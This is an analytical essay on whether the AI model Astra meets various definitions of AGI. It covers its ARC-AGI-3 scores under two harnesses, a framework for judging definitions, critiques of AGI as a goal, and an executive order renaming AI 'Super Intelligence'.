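ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the current state of the environment, carries out the action the model chooses, and repeats the cycle. The standard harness doesn't favour any company's models. The other, which AGI Society calls a provider adapter, preserves Astra's reasoning between requests. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness.

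A hypothetical calculation shows how keeping the reasoning could matter so much. Suppose a level takes 40 actions, and a model infers the correct rule from the record of what has happened so far 98 per cent of the time. If it keeps its reasoning, it has to infer the rule only once, and has a 98 per cent chance of being right. If it has to infer the rule again before every action, its chance of being right all 40 times is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent. Real errors are less independent than this, and a model can recover from a bad move, but small losses at each step can still add up to a much lower score.

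The standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model. The adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do, at least for customers whose software also keeps its reasoning. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that intelligence tests can overestimate or underestimate ability. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Other test-takers seem less able than they are only because the procedure is unfamiliar. The standard score, which is the lower of the two, may somewhat underestimate Astra, since nobody would think less of a person for remembering what they had worked out a minute earlier. The adapter doesn't seem to give Astra any cues about the answers, so there is no obvious reason to suspect a Clever Hans effect in the adapter score.

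Brockman posted on the day of the release that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. He was right about the adapter score, but ARC Prize cautions that saturating the test does not in itself prove AGI. Its stated aim is to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), explains that the test covers "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which are only part of human intelligence. He also doubts that there will ever be a single test for something general.

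A very low score would have been a strong reason to deny that Astra was AGI by Chollet's standard, but that reason no longer applies. However, a system could master every one of these small worlds and still be unable to run a project for a month or tell a reliable source from a poor one.

### Astra against the definitions

OpenAI reported results on many other tests. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. With tools, it scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. OpenAI reported 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work. Astra's lowest result among those AGI Society lists was 41.4 per cent, on AutomationBench. Percentages on different tests aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty, but it is hard to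 read these as the results of a system that is uniformly better than people.

AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing, and found that several of the abilities those tests cover had not been directly evaluated on Astra. It also said that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The table below covers a wider set of definitions, and its verdicts come from applying each definition's exact wording to the evidence about Astra.

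| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models only | Probably passes easy versions, but no direct evidence |
| Chollet: efficiency in learning new skills | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Strong evidence, but no pass mark for AGI |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Mixed results on computer-based work, nothing on physical work | Not shown |
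| HLMI: every task, unaided, better and more cheaply | No evidence for most jobs, including manual ones | Not met |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | No evidence for most occupations | Not shown |
| Karnofsky: a transition like the industrial revolution | No evidence yet, because such effects take years to appear | Too early to tell |
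| Nadella: growth of 10 per cent in the developed world | Growth is far below this | Not met |
| Amodei: powerful AI, with all six properties | Excellent mathematics, but no evidence for several other properties | Not met |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent AGI" | No agreed list of tasks and no known grade | Cannot be settled |
| Hendrycks's team: full marks in ten cognitive domains | No known score; GPT-5 had 57 per cent | No evidence |
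| Metaculus: the "weakly general" system | No accepted demonstration on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten set tasks | No known attempt at the full set | No evidence |

An empty cell in this record means a test is missing, not that the system failed it. Hendrycks's team could test Astra now and might find that it does very well. Other gaps, such as performance in every non-physical occupation, would take far longer to fill, and no developer has an obvious reason to pay for the trials.

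No row contains a plain "yes", though someone who accepted a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as sufficient could put one in the second row. That reading also separates Astra from its predecessors. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24 per cent in the 2025 ARC competition, although that competition used different puzzles. Brockman's claim is therefore most likely to be both true and new under a definition based on learning, but the organisation that built the test rejects the inference from a high score to AGI.

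Forrester is more generous, saying that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent". It accuses independent critics, chiefly Marcus, of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks's team, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, yet he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The two had agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester thinks several of them require something closer to superintelligence.

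The charge has some force, because a person who endorses two standards can always fall back on the harder one. But Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra, and the easier standard would have given him just as good a reason to doubt Huang, since nobody had published a score for Astra on it. Huang could have avoided the argument by choosing a standard himself. Forrester, though sympathetic to the conclusion, also thought Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

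Johnson, another of the experts in Information Age, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. That is true of the term "AGI" on its own, but some particular definitions are clear enough to show that Astra doesn't meet them.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread across several systems, no one system necessarily has them all. OpenAI could count both models towards its own definition because its charter uses the plural "systems", but Brockman and Huang were talking about the release of one model.

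### Aguilera Briones's framework for judging definitions

In June 2026, three months before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones proposed a way to choose among definitions of AGI that lead to different conclusions. It is meant for what the paper calls a "definition-taker", such as a government that has to decide whether someone else's definition is fit to use as a public standard.

The framework starts from the idea that better evidence won't end the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality, such as democracy, over which competent people keep disagreeing because the words both describe a thing and praise it. Calling a machine intelligent is also partly praise, and people can agree completely about what the machine did while disagreeing about which abilities deserve that praise. Aguilera Briones gives the example of researchers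 who claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about the model's behaviour but argued about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect definitions that are precise enough to identify what they measure, that have a named author or organisation behind them, and that come from a journal, a technical report or an influential body.
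2. Sort them by what they count as an achievement: doing tasks, replacing labour, reaching a level, matching a psychological profile or learning efficiently. A sixth position refuses to treat AGI as a yes-or-no question.
3. Grade each group on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim. The grades are ordinal, so they rank definitions without measuring how far apart they are.
4. Audit who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it.

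Sorting definitions by achievement separates those that require "human-level" AI but measure different things. The user then applies the graded definitions to a particular claim. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the procedure isn't neutral about what a public standard needs. It is meant to treat every definition the same way and to make its values explicit so that people can challenge them.

The audit is the most original part, and it is easy to apply to the September claims. Brockman and Huang wrote no standard, so there was nothing to certify, verify or revise, and both their companies stood to gain from the claims. ARC-AGI-3 does much better because ARC Prize wrote the test, ran it on another organisation's model, and published the lower score along with the higher one. OpenAI's charter is in between. Its wording is public, but OpenAI wrote it, and no outside body is now responsible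 for certifying that a system meets it.

An audit gives reason to check some claims more carefully than others, but it can't establish which definition is correct. A government without its own AI laboratory can't expect much more from an audit.

The framework also needs checking. Aguilera Briones chose and grouped the definitions and did all the scoring, and says that validation would require other people to apply the framework and compare their results. Two scorers might agree that a definition is vague but differ by a grade or two on each criterion, which could change the ranking. The demonstration also uses evidence from 2024 and 2025. After Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the negative verdict under definitions based on learning efficiency most needs rechecking.

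How well a definition of AGI works also depends on its purpose. People use these definitions to judge claims, coordinate research, forecast, and give early warning. Judging a claim requires a fixed test and a trusted examiner. Early warning can tolerate some false alarms, but the signal must come before the event. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence for settling whether AGI exists, but a government would want to know at once about a sudden rise in machines' ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

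### Whether AGI should be the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to stop organising their work around the term. They avoid defining it themselves, and argue that it does damage because people use the same word without having a common goal.

The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which frequent use of a familiar word makes people think they agree. The response to Huang's post is a fair example, as three words started an argument among people who had different standards in mind. Another trap is bad science. A researcher who sets out to show that a model has "imagination", without saying what result would count against it, can interpret almost any outcome as support. The paper also objects to treating a choice of goal as purely technical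 when it involves political or ethical values.

The other traps concern how researchers choose goals and who takes part. In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt, rather than scientific or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of record benchmark scores in this category. In 2025 they were already sceptical of ARC, which they thought would become another score for companies to chase in front of the media. Brockman's announcement that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated, on the day his company began selling Astra, fits that prediction well, though it doesn't show that the test measured nothing.

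They use "generality debt" to mean relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. If a hospital buys a general model without deciding whether it will write letters or suggest diagnoses, the hospital still has to choose a use and test the model for it, probably after staff have started using the model. The last trap is excluding disciplines and communities that might have proposed other goals.

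As a remedy, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue several specific goals at once and to include a wider range of people in choosing them. If the field does need one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is a kinder aim than outperforming people at paid work, but it is at least as vague. One laboratory could pursue it by building an AI tutor, and another by refusing to build one.

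There is a reasonable case for keeping AGI as a goal. Adams and colleagues settled for a high-level goal in 2012 because researchers could agree on nothing more precise, and a rough common direction may be more useful than none. AGI also names a property, breadth, that a list of specific goals would miss. A list such as better translation and better weather forecasts would give nobody a reason to ask whether one system can learn everything on the list and many things that aren't on it, which is the question that led to ARC-AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested concepts can be valuable. They cite work on privacy, where continuing disagreement lets the concept adapt to new technology, and lawmakers and engineers still manage to work with it.

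This defence works better for AGI as a subject of study than as a goal. Forecasters and governments have good reasons to study how general AI systems are becoming, whatever word they use. An engineer judging whether this month's model is an improvement needs a narrower question, and so does an investor. Morris and colleagues treat AGI as a goal, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't count them as an example of the illusion of consensus, because their paper explicitly examines how accounts of AGI differ. The harm seems to come mostly from using the word as though everybody knew what it meant, which is how Huang used it.

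### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty. Agencies don't have to revise old regulations or contracts.

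For now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. As summarised in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, from the law firm Wiley, the definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This functional definition sets no standard of performance and doesn't mention generality, so a junk email filter would appear to qualify along with Astra. Schlangen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name*, reports that by early November the Department of Homeland Security was calling its public list of AI uses the "Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory".

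Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean something else, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, use "artificial superintelligence" for AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader who sees that an agency has 200 "super intelligence" systems now has to know who wrote the sentence to tell which meaning is intended. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) mentions a more practical problem for companies that monitor federal rules, which is that a document entirely about AI may never use the term "artificial intelligence".

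The order's reason for the new name is that government language should reflect "the transformative capabilities of these technologies", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026). That is a reason to praise the technology, and it would fit some systems covered by the definition far better than others. Gallie's mixture of description and praise is unusually easy to see here because only the praise changed.

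The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation defining super intelligence, which put the deadline at 28 November 2026. In the proposal, he has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the current one, and list the changes that other statutes would need. Congress would still have to pass the legislation. No proposal appears to have become public by 4 December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he only had to send the text to the president. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be published.

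Trump has claimed that the new name will apply more widely than the order provides. In October he wrote that the administration would be "officially BANNING" the old term in relevant documents "and everything else". In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

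Changing the statutory definition would matter much more than changing the name. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* predicts that the proposal will affect laws on research funding and on federal work on AI standards. If Congress kept the current scope, those laws would still cover both junk-mail filters and frontier models. If it replaced the current definition with one that limited "super intelligence" to systems that exceed human abilities, many ordinary systems, including some that make decisions about people's benefits or visas, could fall outside laws that now cover them. Congress would also have to specify which people a system must outperform, at which tasks, and who would test it.
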